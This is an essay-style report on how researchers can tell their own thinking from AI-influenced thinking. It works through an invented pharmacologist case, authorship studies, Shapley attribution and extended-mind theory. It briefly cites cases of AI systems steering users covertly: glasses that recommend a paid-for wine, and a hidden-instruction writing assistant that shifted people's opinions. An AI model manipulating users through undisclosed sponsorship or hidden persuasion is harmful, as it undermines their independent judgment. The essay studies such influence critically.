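# Telling a researcher's own thinking from AI-shaped thinking when ideas are developed with AI

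## What are we asking when we ask whose idea it is?

Co-ideation is when a person and an AI system develop ideas through back-and-forth exchange. In research, it mostly happens in a chat window. A scientist describes a problem, the system suggests ideas, and she accepts some and objects to others until she has a hypothesis she did not have before. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) report that researchers now use AI for tasks such as brainstorming hypotheses, formulating research questions, designing experiments and refining arguments. They describe AI as a contributor that is increasingly hard to observe.

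Researchers commonly develop ideas with AI. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, sorted more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to OpenAI's ChatGPT. According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), 68% of those scientists had sent at least three messages exploring or refining research ideas. In about 35% of the messages about ideas, the scientist wanted help with a specific question. In about 36% the scientist asked ChatGPT to improve an existing idea, and in about 23% to propose research questions. The figures are rough because software sorted the messages without anyone reading them, and they describe keen users because the scientists had signed up for OpenAI's plan for researchers. Surveys also suggest that the practice is common. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, a Google study,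 found that nearly half of some 600 scientists use some form of AI every day, and the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2025) lists testing ideas among researchers' most common uses. Liao considers it an open question how many AI-generated ideas appear in final papers, as 许 (2026) reports in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*.

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Its developers then train it further to give replies that people find helpful. When a researcher types a prompt, the model computes a probability for each possible next word or fragment of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The suggestions therefore depend on what the researcher typed, the earlier turns of the conversation, and patterns in the training text. Imteyaz,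 Rifat and colleagues (2026), in *Nobody Did This*, a proposal for a workshop on AI in collaborative work, call the result "the most plausible completion", shaped by the conventions and biases of the training text. A plausible completion can still be new. *Who gets credit when AI joins the team?*, from Northeastern Global News, notes that AI recently disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős that had stumped experts for decades.

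### A pharmacologist and a chatbot

The following case is invented. A pharmacologist notices that a drug she studies works less well at night, and she asks a chatbot why. The reply lists five explanations:

- the gut absorbs less of the drug at night;
- the tissue on which the drug acts responds less;
- the symptoms themselves get worse after dark;
- patients skip the evening dose;
- the liver clears the drug from the blood faster.

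She checks her own trial data. Blood levels peak just as high after an evening dose as after a morning one, so absorption is not the cause. At equal blood levels the drug works equally well at any hour, which rules out a change in the tissue's response. Patients on placebo do no worse at night than by day, and nurses watched every patient swallow every dose. The remaining explanation is the liver, and blood levels do fall faster overnight.

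Then she draws an inference that was not in the chatbot's reply. If the liver's pace follows the body clock, then in night-shift workers whose clocks have reversed, the fast phase should come during the day, and the drug should work less well for them then. She designs a trial to test this.

Researchers who have just developed an idea in a way similar to the liver explanation give conflicting answers about whose idea it is. Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns Creativity and Who Does the Work?*, gave 54 researchers a system that could suggest ideas, write them up as proposals and criticise the result. Each researcher spent 35 to 40 minutes on a proposal in their own field, then estimated what percentage of the contribution was theirs and what percentage was the AI's, and labelled the proposal as a whole. Of 51 valid answers, 8 called the proposal human work, 16 called it AI work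 and 27 called it co-created.

The reasons people gave are more informative than their percentages. One doctoral student claimed 70% because the idea was the student's own and the AI was "just polishing it". Another also thought the high-level idea was their own but gave the AI 80%, because it had supplied the technical details, which determine how the study would be carried out. Others based their answers on who had been in control. Liu and colleagues had asked for personal beliefs about responsibility or credit, without offering a legal or philosophical definition. The two students may well agree about who did what, but they differ over what makes an idea someone's own.

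The pharmacologist's case has at least five boundaries between assistance and intellectual contribution, and they fall in different places. In *The Age of LLMs*, a 2026 conference session, Rogers, Augenstein and Sinatra ask where assistance ends and intellectual contribution begins, which suggests a single boundary.

### Five questions in one

Origin, the plainest of them, is about who first produced a given idea or part of it. The chatbot first produced the liver explanation, and the pharmacologist first produced the prediction about night-shift workers. Origin here concerns only the two parties to the conversation. Somebody had very probably written about daily rhythms in the liver long before, and the model's training text may well have included it, but finding out who thought of it first in the history of pharmacology would take a literature search.

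Where an idea came from does not depend on who typed it. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, imagine two students. One types every word of an essay, but the AI proposed its central thesis and restructured key paragraphs. The other dictates every goal and constraint over a hundred turns and uses the AI as a typist. A teacher who sees only the two essays cannot tell these cases apart, and may well think the first student's essay is more original.

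Influence is any change in what a person thinks that would not have happened without the AI's contribution. An AI can influence an idea it did not originate. The pharmacologist came up with the night-shift prediction, but she derived it from the liver explanation, which she might never have had without the chatbot's list. Kim and colleagues point out that a clarifying question, a draft or an exposed error can also lead a person to formulate something the AI never stated. An AI can also originate an idea and have little influence. Suppose the pharmacologist had already planned to plot the overnight blood levels the next morning and would have seen the pattern herself. The chatbot would still be the origin of the explanation, but it would only have saved her a day. Influence is therefore much harder to establish than origin, because it depends on what she would have thought without the chatbot.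 Imteyaz described the difficulty to Northeastern Global News as telling what is yours from "the whisper from the agent".

Felt ownership is a person's sense that an idea is theirs, whatever its origin. Psychologists call it psychological ownership, and *Vibe Interventions* (2026) says it can grow from perceived control, intimate knowledge and investment of oneself. After a week with the blood data, the pharmacologist has all three, so the liver explanation may feel entirely hers. Felt ownership is also distinct from what people claim in public. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) cites earlier work in which people were willing to claim authorship of AI-generated content they did not feel they owned.

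Felt ownership matters because it may affect whether anyone pursues an idea. In research on goals written by AI, *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) found that people's initial sense of ownership predicted whether they began to act. Codreanu and colleagues report that scientists face a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Testing a hypothesis can take a great deal of work, as a trial among night-shift workers would, and somebody has to want to do it.

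A person can feel that an idea is their own and still doubt whether they have thought it through. In *The Day AI Made Me Question My Own Thinking*, Code (2026), who studies how people learn, describes using ChatGPT to organise an essay. The argument, examples and conclusions still seemed hers, but she closed the laptop, wondering whether she had wrestled with them enough. This is one person's account, but it separates feeling that an idea is one's own from endorsing it. Code doubted her endorsement, which means accepting an idea on reflection, for reasons one can state and defend.

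The pharmacologist passes that test. If a sceptical colleague asks why the gut could not be responsible, she can point to the peaks in the blood data. A participant in the study by Liu and colleagues describes the opposite case, in which the system's text was easier to accept as true because it cited papers and sounded reasonable, and the participant had not worked through the reasoning. Imteyaz and colleagues say such a person has procedural ownership, because she prompted, reviewed and accepted, but not authorship that would survive scrutiny. Endorsement does not depend on where an idea came from. Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, gives the example of a scientist who reviews a colleague's paper for a journal. An objection that came from a model may be acceptable, provided the reviewer has assessed it independently, agrees with it and can defend it. If she cannot, in Ye's view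 nobody owns the judgment, even though her name is on the review.

The remaining question is who gets credit or blame, and facts about the conversation alone can't answer it because the answer depends on a profession's rules and expectations. Ye argues that a full record of an AI's part in a piece of work can serve as evidence but cannot settle whether that part was legitimate, whether it should reduce anyone's credit, or who must answer for the harm if the work is wrong. Credit and blame also don't always go together. Ye's reviewer bears formal responsibility for a judgment she cannot explain. Journalists in Chinese newsrooms, Ye's other case, may understand and stand behind every line of a story and still lose credit if colleagues learn that AI helped, so many of them keep quiet about it. Something similar could happen to the pharmacologist. No one will blame the chatbot if the night-shift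 trial fails, but if it succeeds, some colleagues may credit her with the trial and think less of her part in the hypothesis.

Small changes to the story change some of these answers but not others. If she never opens her data and keeps the liver explanation because it sounds right, its origin is the same and it may feel just as much her own, but the endorsement is gone. If she had written "liver?" in a notebook a month earlier, the origin would be hers, but the chatbot's influence would remain if its list was the reason she took the note seriously.

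### What depends on the answers

Honest disclosure depends mainly on origin and influence. Most journals let authors use AI if they declare it, but few authors do, according to the ethicist Sebastian Porsdam Mann, whom 许 quotes. Some may stay silent deliberately, but an author can also mislead in good faith, by reporting felt ownership when asked about origin or by trusting memory too much. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) found that people often misremember which ideas they had with AI and which without. They note that the error can also hurt the author, who loses credit she deserved if she wrongly declares her own idea as AI-generated.

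A researcher's confidence in a hypothesis is calibrated when it is as strong as her evidence warrants. The pharmacologist's evidence is her blood data. The liver explanation also appeared on a chatbot's list, and this adds some support, since a model trained on a large literature tends to produce explanations that experts have found reasonable. But it adds much less than a measurement would. Suppose she later forgets the list and believes she reasoned her way to the liver unaided. If she then asks a chatbot for its view and it names the liver, she will be tempted to treat the answer as a second opinion, although it only repeats the suggestion that gave her the idea.

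The same double counting can occur across a whole field. When several researchers arrive separately at one hypothesis, others reasonably take their agreement as evidence for it. Suppose, for illustration, that a pharmacologist working unaided is three times as likely to settle on the liver explanation if it is true as if it is false. Three who settle on it separately multiply the odds in its favour by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. Three who all took it from the same model's list may multiply the odds by only 3, because their choices came from a single source. If each laboratory collected its own blood data, those data still count separately, but the agreement about where to look does not. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant whom 许 also quotes, has a related worry that researchers who take their ideas from AI will crowd into the same popular topics.

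In research training, the student's development matters more than the hypothesis. A supervisor who reads a doctoral student's proposal wants to know whether the student could produce the next one. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* reports higher performance but lower retention when students worked with the chatbot, and retention matters more for someone who is there to learn. One research scientist in the study by Liu and colleagues feared that skills would erode without learners or experts noticing, and urged junior researchers in particular to use such systems carefully. An established pharmacologist can perhaps be content with ideas she endorses, wherever they came from, but her student also needs practice in coming up with ideas.

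## Can an idea with two sources be divided between them?

All thinking has outside causes. The pharmacologist learned about the body clock from a teacher, about the liver from textbooks, and about reading blood-level curves from an older colleague. Somebody else invented the method her laboratory uses to measure the drug. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, go further and suggest that a child's brain develops in ways that rely on the language and tools around it. So "my own thinking" cannot mean thinking without outside causes.

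If that is right, a chatbot may seem to change very little. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) begin *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* with an example from conversation. A speaker is explaining that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but that his writing is too... and can't find the word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker accepts it and finishes the sentence. The word came from the colleague, but the opinion was the speaker's, and it would have been just as much the speaker's if an AI system had supplied the word through an earpiece.

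### How a chatbot differs from a colleague

An outside source does not disqualify an idea, but one difference between a chatbot and a colleague is that a chatbot advises a huge number of people and gives much the same list to anyone who asks much the same question. The board game Go provided an early example of this effect. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with moves that broke with long tradition, including one that AlphaGo gave a human a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes research that replayed 300 years of human matches and counted how often a similar program would have picked the human's move. Agreement rose steeply from 2017, when such a program became available to the public. Copying is a natural explanation, though the timing does not prove it. A player may understand such a move thoroughly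 and still be playing the same new move as everyone else who trained with the program.

A colleague and a chatbot also differ in fluency. A colleague with half an idea usually hesitates and trails off, so the listener has to finish the thought, and a good deal of it becomes hers. The chatbot's five explanations came fully written, and the four wrong ones read as well as the right one. O'Sullivan, in *Writing is thinking*, an essay on AI-assisted writing, points out that readers take prose as evidence that somebody has worked through a problem and noticed the obvious objection. Prose from a language model gives the same impression even when nobody has done that work.

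Colleagues also remember what they contributed. If the pharmacologist publishes the liver hypothesis without crediting the man who suggested it over lunch, he will notice and may complain, and she knows this when she writes her acknowledgements. Chatbots can now have some memory too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes software that is built around a model and stores logs of past interactions, which it retrieves when they are relevant. Such a log may well be a better record than anyone's memory of the lunch. But a chatbot has no claim to credit and will not complain if it is left out, so the log may go unread unless she chooses to check it.

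Evans, Robbins and Bryson argue that an AI system cannot be a collaborator because collaborators must share intentions, bear moral responsibility and have a say in the goals. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), who report this argument in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, reply that newer systems have a kind of say. For example, an AI agent asked for a climate report might shift the topic from the cost of cutting emissions to the ethics of adaptation. Settling this dispute could help the pharmacologist decide whether she had a partner, but not which of her thoughts were her own.

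### Taking one contributor away

An obvious way to find out how much the AI contributed is the counterfactual test, in which we consider whether the idea would have arisen without one of the contributors. The trial in night-shift workers can illustrate this with invented numbers. The pharmacologist alone would have had a 0.3 probability of conceiving the trial, since she would first have had to think of the liver herself. The chatbot alone would have had a probability of 0, because nobody would have asked it anything. Together, their probability is 1.

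Removing the chatbot lowers the probability from 1 to 0.3, a loss of 0.7. Removing her lowers it from 1 to 0, a loss of 1. These losses show how much each contributor mattered, but they can't be shares of the idea, because they sum to 1.7 and shares must sum to 1. The sum is too high because 0.7 of the probability depends on both contributors being there, so it is counted in both losses.

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, has a standard method for turning such numbers into shares. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defines it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random. Let the contributors join one at a time, note how much each adds on arrival, and average over all the orders in which they could have joined. In symbols, if v(S) is what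 a group S can achieve, a contributor's value is the average of v(S with her) − v(S), where S is whoever arrived before her. Two contributors can arrive in only two orders:

| Order of joining | The pharmacologist adds | The chatbot adds |
|---|---|---|
| She joins first | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The chatbot joins first | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.35 |

These shares do sum to 1. Shapley had also shown that only this rule meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and a player's share in two games combined is the sum of her shares in each.

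If the 0.3 were 0, she would never have thought of the trial alone. Whoever joined second would then add all the value, so the split would be even. Shapley works through the same case with gloves. One trader has a left glove and another has a right glove. A pair sells for a dollar and a single glove is worthless, so each trader gets fifty cents. That is a sensible way to divide a dollar, but it doesn't measure which glove did more to make the pair.

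The shares also depend on who else was available. If one trader has a right glove and two others each have a left glove, the owner of the right glove gets about 67 cents and the others about 17 cents each. Now suppose two chatbots could have supplied the liver explanation, and the pharmacologist needed only one and opened only one. Her share rises from a half to two thirds, and each chatbot gets a sixth, including the one she never opened, even though the conversation is the same. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls the measure "an a priori evaluation of the prospects of a player". It estimates, before the game starts, what a player can expect, whereas the pharmacologist wants to know what happened.

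A different rule would give different shares from the same numbers. If shares were proportional to what each contributor could have done alone, she would get everything, because her number is 0.3 and the chatbot's is 0.

Nobody observed the 0.3. She did the work once, with the chatbot, and cannot repeat it as someone who hasn't seen the chatbot's list. Researchers could give the problem to a hundred similar pharmacologists without AI and count how many thought of the trial, but that would give a rate for people like her, and she may be better or worse than they are. O'Sullivan makes a similar point about writing. Someone who lets a model turn a hunch into an argument cannot know whether she would have reached the same argument herself, because she skipped the work through which she would have found out.

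The chatbot's 0 is easier to check, since anyone can run the model again on the bare question. But someone has to decide what "without her" means. If a colleague would have put the same problem to the chatbot and had an even chance of arriving at the same trial, the 0 becomes 0.5. Her share then falls to 0.40 and the chatbot's rises to 0.60, although neither did anything differently.

Mukherjee and Chang use "unmappability" to mean that in many cases nobody can in practice trace the elements of a work to the human or the machine. Some of these facts exist but are lost. There is a true answer to who first produced the liver explanation, even if nobody kept the chat. There may also be one to whether she would have thought of the trial alone, although she will never learn it. But there may be no true percentage for each contributor's share. Somebody who knew that the numbers were 0.3, 0 and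 1 would still have to choose a rule for dividing the part that needed both contributors. The doctoral students in the study by Liu and colleagues, one of whom claimed 70% of a proposal while another claimed 20%, were choosing different rules rather than measuring a hidden quantity badly.

Mukherjee and Chang conclude that the law may have to treat human and machine contributions as equivalent. A researcher does not have to do the same, whether or not that approach is right for the law. In the pharmacologist's case, there is no natural way to divide the whole idea into percentages, but its parts have separate origins. The chatbot produced the liver explanation, and she produced the inference about night-shift workers.

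### Four accounts of what makes a thought one's own

Even without assigning percentages, she can ask whether each part of the idea is hers. On the simplest account, a thought is hers if she produced it first. This test gives clear answers, but some are wrong. Suppose the chatbot, after listing the liver, had asked what she would expect in people whose body clocks have reversed. Almost any competent pharmacologist would answer that the drug should work less well for them during the day. She would have stated the prediction first, so it would count as hers, even though the chatbot's question contributed more to it than she did. This is indirect influence, in which one party's contribution leads the other to state an idea that the first has not stated. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates takes an enslaved boy through a geometry problem with similar questions and then maintains that the boy's answers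 were all his own, which gives the boy too much credit.

Harry Frankfurt held roughly that a desire is a person's own, wherever it came from, when she reflects on it and wants it to move her. An addict who hates his craving has it but does not endorse it. If the same is true of ideas, the liver explanation became the pharmacologist's own when she considered and accepted it. Frankfurt asks for less than Ye asks of a reviewer, since a person can endorse a desire without being able to give reasons for it.

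Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo offer the best counterexample to Frankfurt. They imagine a diner in AI glasses who is having fish on a hot day and wants a fresh white wine. As he hesitates, the AI names one that suits his taste and that he might have picked himself had he noticed it on the list. The same is true of two other wines, but this one's producer has paid for promotion. The diner endorses his choice wholeheartedly, and he is right that the wine goes with fish, but he thought of it rather than the other two because of that payment. People can reflect on the reasons for and against an idea, but they can't compare it with options that never occurred to them.

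Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo suggest that an AI assistant used in research might recommend references by authors whose universities had bought a marketing package. *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction* (Noller, 2025) collects related criticism, including Haraldsen's argument that many digital systems serve corporate interests that diverge from those of their users. The problem can also arise without any payment. If the chatbot's list had left out a sixth explanation that also fitted the blood data, the pharmacologist would have endorsed the liver explanation just as sincerely.

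Alfred Mele and John Christman therefore look at how a person came to have an attitude. In Mele's best-known example, Ann has become a hard-working philosopher by her own choices over many years. Her colleague Beth is easy-going until brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Both now endorse hard work with equal conviction, but Beth's new values bypassed her capacity to assess them, so Mele denies that they are authentically hers. Christman asks whether the person would have resisted the process if she had attended to it. His test works well for the wine, since a diner who learned of the payment would probably object. The pharmacologist also passes, since she tested each explanation against her data.

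A patient tutor is a harder case for this account. Suppose the chatbot had led her through the whole argument for the night-shift trial, hiding nothing and waiting at each step until she was convinced. Nothing would have bypassed her reasoning, and she would have no complaint about the process, but the trial would still be the chatbot's idea, which she had learned. The account also seems to exclude ideas that are clearly a person's own, such as those that come to them in the shower without any reasoning they are aware of. Defenders can answer that only outside interference counts as bypassing, but then they have to say which of a chatbot's replies are interference and which are information, and that is most of the original problem.

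The literature on epistemic autonomy, roughly the ability to think for oneself, suggests a fourth account, on which a thought is one's own if one understands it and can defend it without relying on someone else's word. O'Sullivan has a version of this for writers, who he thinks find out by writing which forms of a hunch they can defend. This account is probably the most useful of the four in practice, because a sceptical colleague can test for it in a short conversation. Some tests of authorship similarly require researchers to give the reasons behind their decisions. But the account includes too much, since a good biology teacher understands natural selection and can defend it, though it was not her idea. It also excludes too much. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan filled notebooks with formulas that were his own, even though he gave no proofs for them.

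In these counterexamples, "my own idea" is ambiguous. It can mean an idea I thought of, or one I believe for my own reasons rather than because someone else said so. Origin concerns the first meaning, and the other three accounts concern the second. The liver explanation is the pharmacologist's own by those three accounts but not by origin. The prediction about night-shift workers is hers by all four, although the chatbot influenced it a good deal. If she tells a colleague that the liver explanation was "my idea", she may mean only that she has checked it and believes it, but the colleague will probably think she came up with it.

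### Could the chatbot be part of her mind?

Clark and Chalmers give a reason to doubt that the person and the chatbot are two parties, as this report has so far assumed. In their thought experiment, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address in it and goes too. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. They argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it, and that part of his mind is therefore in the notebook. If a chatbot could be like the notebook, the liver explanation would have come from the pharmacologist's own extended mind, and there would be no second party to share it with.

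Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case clear. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information in it, and he automatically endorses what he reads there. He also consciously endorsed each entry at some time in the past, which is why he wrote it down. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether belief requires this last feature.

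The pharmacologist's chatbot lacks the last two. She had never endorsed the liver explanation before she read it, and she checked it when she did. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that this holds for good use of language models in general. Nobody should automatically endorse their output, so a model used well is "consulted, not extended". This is awkward for anyone who hopes to use the extended mind to claim a chatbot's ideas. The researcher who most resembles Otto accepts whatever appears on the screen and could not defend it to a colleague.

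O'Sullivan objects to comparing a language model with Otto's notebook, because the notebook stores what Otto has already worked through, whereas the model does the working through. This is a good objection to the notebook example, but Clark and Chalmers have others. Scrabble players shuffle their tiles to help them think of words. Tetris players rotate falling blocks on the screen, which takes about 300 milliseconds including the choice of button, compared with about 1,000 to rotate them mentally. They do this partly to find out whether a block will fit, so they have not worked out the answer beforehand. Later theorists of the extended mind, whom *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes, no longer require a tool to do what a brain could do. They require only that the tool complements the brain and that the thinking would go differently without it, and a chatbot easily meets that standard.

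But a Scrabble player moves the tiles and spots the word herself. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo compare thinking with tools to pottery, in which the form emerges as the potter's hands work the clay. Generative AI, they write, is like clay that has started to shape itself in anticipation of the potter's movements. So O'Sullivan's objection still holds in a narrower form. It matters that something other than the pharmacologist was producing candidate explanations, even if it does not matter much that she had not stored the liver explanation in advance.

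In an interview quoted on Stephen Downes's website, Clark predicts that people will routinely extend their minds with more personalised AI, provided that the outside information is properly integrated with what the brain knows. In *ChatGPT, extended* (2025), Smart, Clowes and Clark ask instead whether a language model could have an extended mind. They connected one to a database of 58 of Clark's publications and called the result Digital Andy.

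Two of their arguments also apply to the pharmacologist. Smart and colleagues imagine that Inga, whose memory is fine, looks the address up in a notebook anyway. They see no reason to treat her differently from Otto merely because she could have remembered it. By the same reasoning, the pharmacologist's 0.3 chance of conceiving the trial alone, which largely determined her Shapley share, has no bearing on whether the chatbot was part of her thinking. The other argument concerns who starts the process. Otto opens his notebook himself, but in Digital Andy a separate program fetches the passages and passes them to the model. Smart, the lead author, considers this a reason not to call the model extended, though his co-authors do not all agree. On this point the pharmacologist is like Otto because she typed the question, unlike the diner, whose glasses spoke without being asked.

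Even if the chatbot were part of the researcher's mind, that would not settle who gets the credit. Clark and Chalmers allow that a person's beliefs may be held partly by other people, such as a spouse, a waiter who knows her favourite meals, or a collaborator. If a collaborator can be part of the researcher's mind and still deserve his name on the paper, an idea can come from her extended mind without being hers alone.

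Clark keeps the human being at the centre of the extended system. "Cognition is organism centered even when it is not organism bound," he writes in a passage that *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* explains that theorists of distributed cognition, by contrast, study how people and their tools coordinate a piece of thinking, and do not take the individual as the only unit. On their approach, one could say that the pair had the idea. That may be a fair description, but the pharmacologist still has to tell her colleagues what she did.

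### Between a notebook and a colleague

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo use the term "midtended cognition" for cases where a generative AI system's contributions become part of a person's own intentional making of something, and she keeps some sense of agency or authorship over the result. The term blends "intended" and "extended", and builds on a term from *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024). They think generative AI falls between a notebook, which generates nothing, and a colleague, who is an autonomous agent with purposes. An AI system's output has a purposeful structure, but that structure derives from human writing and feedback.

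Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo's scheme has two dimensions. Width is how much the system takes into account, from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written and read. Depth is how finely the person's and the system's contributions interleave. At the shallow end, which they call conversation, the person and the system exchange finished pieces or whole paragraphs, and they place ordinary use of ChatGPT here. In midtended cognition, which is deeper, the system completes a sentence while the writer is forming it, or fills in a drawing while the designer is still sketching. Programmers who rely heavily on code completion already work partly like this. Brain implants are at the deepest end.

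The pharmacologist's case is fairly easy because the list reached her in a chat, as a separate piece of text that she can point to afterwards. Suppose instead that she had been drafting in an editor that completes sentences and draws on her earlier papers. She types "the drug may work less well at night because", and the editor suggests "the liver clears it faster" in grey text. She presses a key to accept it and keeps writing. A minute later, she may be unable to tell whether she was about to type those words herself or would never have had the thought.

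Midtended cognition describes that moment well, but it doesn't establish whose idea the liver was. The definition requires only a sense of authorship, and Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo admit that people may adopt a suggestion because it is close to what they were thinking, or out of trust, laziness or fear that their own standards are lower than the machine's. They also accept that a sense of authorship does not guarantee an authentic product. In one of their examples, a smart tennis racket adjusts a player's movements. She may feel that her actions flow without interruption while the racket intervenes at a scale she is not fully aware of. The interventions of an editor tuned to the pharmacologist's papers could be just as hard to notice, and its developer might also have trained it on content from a paying sponsor.

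## How do AI suggestions change what a researcher thinks?

In a randomised study of 310 researchers by Trobinger, Doshi and Chai, the less experienced ones took up more of the AI's suggestions. Perhaps knowing a field well makes it easier to turn down a suggestion. But experience can't be assigned at random, and junior researchers may differ from senior ones in other ways, such as how used they are to working with chatbots.

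Suggestions can also influence a researcher who rejects them, though this influence is less visible than uptake. The pharmacologist kept one of the chatbot's five explanations, but the four she rejected still changed what she did. Because the chatbot had suggested the gut as a cause, she looked at how high the drug's blood levels peaked. She correctly rejected that explanation, but the same curves showed her that the levels fell faster overnight, which was evidence for the explanation she kept.

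### Starting points

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or idea one sees, even after deliberately moving away from it. Suppose the chatbot had added that the liver might clear the drug 20% faster at night. The pharmacologist knows this is a guess, so she plans her trial around a more cautious 15%. If the true figure is 5%, she has adjusted too little and her trial will be far too small, because detecting a difference one third the size takes roughly nine times as many patients.

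Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found something similar with stories. They asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could ask OpenAI's GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Software then scored, from 0 to 100, how similar each story was to an AI idea on the same topic. Stories written alone averaged about 83, and access to AI ideas raised the score by about 4 points.

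The increase was almost the same whether people could ask for one idea or five, although Doshi and Hauser compared each story only with the first idea its writer received. Later ideas may have done little to reduce the first idea's influence, or GPT-4's ideas on a given topic may have been so alike that a story similar to one was similar to all of them.

Experience doesn't reliably protect people from anchoring. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before deciding on a sentence, and gave longer sentences after higher rolls. In another, estate agents who averaged seven to nine years in the job anchored on asking prices the experimenters had manipulated. These results are compatible with what Trobinger and colleagues found, since a senior researcher can reject most suggestions and still stay close to the first one.

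The dice are the clearest case because a roll contains no information about a crime, so any shift towards it is a mistake. A chatbot's first suggestion usually contains some information, so a researcher who moves towards it has been influenced but may also have learned something.

### What the list leaves out

The pharmacologist settled on the liver by elimination, which works only if the list of explanations is complete. If she had started by giving each of the five explanations a probability of 20%, ruling out four would leave the liver at 100%. If she had instead given each one 16% and reserved 20% for anything the list had missed, the same four eliminations would leave the liver at 16/36, or 44%.

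This assumes that whatever is missing from the list would fit her data as well as the liver explanation does, and at least one candidate might. If the kidneys excreted the drug faster at night, blood levels would also fall faster. Even if she judged every item on the list correctly, the list would still have made her more than twice as confident as she should be.

A list can also affect a whole field if many researchers receive nearly the same one. Doshi and Hauser also tested this. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. Access to up to five AI ideas raised ratings of novelty by 8.1% and of usefulness by 9.0%, where usefulness meant roughly whether the story suited its audience and could become a published book. Writers who had scored low on a word test of creativity gained the most, and the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

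Individual writers did better with AI, but their stories also became more alike. Each story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points. Among people writing alone, the whole range of similarity scores was only 8.1 points.

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite effect on variety. Its 844 participants ranked example uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre or a shoe, by creativity, and then thought up creative uses of their own. In the control condition, all six examples came from earlier participants. In the other conditions, a few or many came from ChatGPT-3.5, with or without a label saying so. Each answer became an example for later participants, in chains of 20.

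Answers were more varied in the conditions with many AI examples than in the control condition. The effect size was 0.31 with labels and 0.26 without, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every value in one condition exceeds every value in the other. The answers were no more original, as scored by a model trained on human ratings.

The two experiments differ in several ways. Ashkinaze and colleagues point out that their participants only saw AI ideas, whereas people in most other studies work with an AI system. They also note that their design resembles group brainstorming rather than a person working alone. The two experiments also used different models and tasks, and neither can show which of these differences matters.

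The comparison groups probably explain much of the difference between the two results. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers saw nobody else's ideas, so each started somewhere different, while GPT-4 gave the other writers a common source. In the later experiment, unaided participants read one another's answers, which grew more alike as the chains went on. ChatGPT's examples came from outside the chain and interrupted this. If so, an AI system makes ideas more alike when it replaces independent starting points, and more varied when it introduces outside ideas to a group that is already converging.

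Both could happen to the pharmacologist. If her laboratory has agreed for years that patients skip their evening dose, the chatbot's list will widen the discussion. But the field will probably consider fewer explanations if she and fifty researchers in other laboratories all ask a chatbot instead of starting from their own data.

Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* describes an analysis of research proposals to two large American funders, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. The more AI help scientists had used, the closer their ideas were to research that had already won funding. This pattern also held across proposals by the same scientist, so it does not arise only because cautious people use more AI. But AI use was not randomly assigned, and scientists may turn to AI mainly for their safer proposals.

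The kind of help also matters. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people produced more diverse ideas with an AI system that asked them questions than with one that took the lead. The averages differed by about three quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.74).

### Wording that carries a framing

The wording of a fact can influence a researcher's next idea even when she already accepts the fact. "The liver clears the drug faster at night" and "the evening dose is too small" could both describe the pharmacologist's blood data. She read the first, which raises questions about the body clock, and her next idea was a trial in night-shift workers. If she had read the second, she might have designed a trial of larger evening doses and never thought about shift work.

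The best experiments on this kind of influence concern opinions rather than hypotheses. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others had an assistant running on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which suggested how to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue in one group that social media is good for society, and in the other that it is bad.

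People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to write sentences supporting the assistant's position. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant had favoured social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effects on attitudes were small (d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one). If answers followed a bell curve, a person with the favourable assistant would be more favourable towards social media than a person from the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect.

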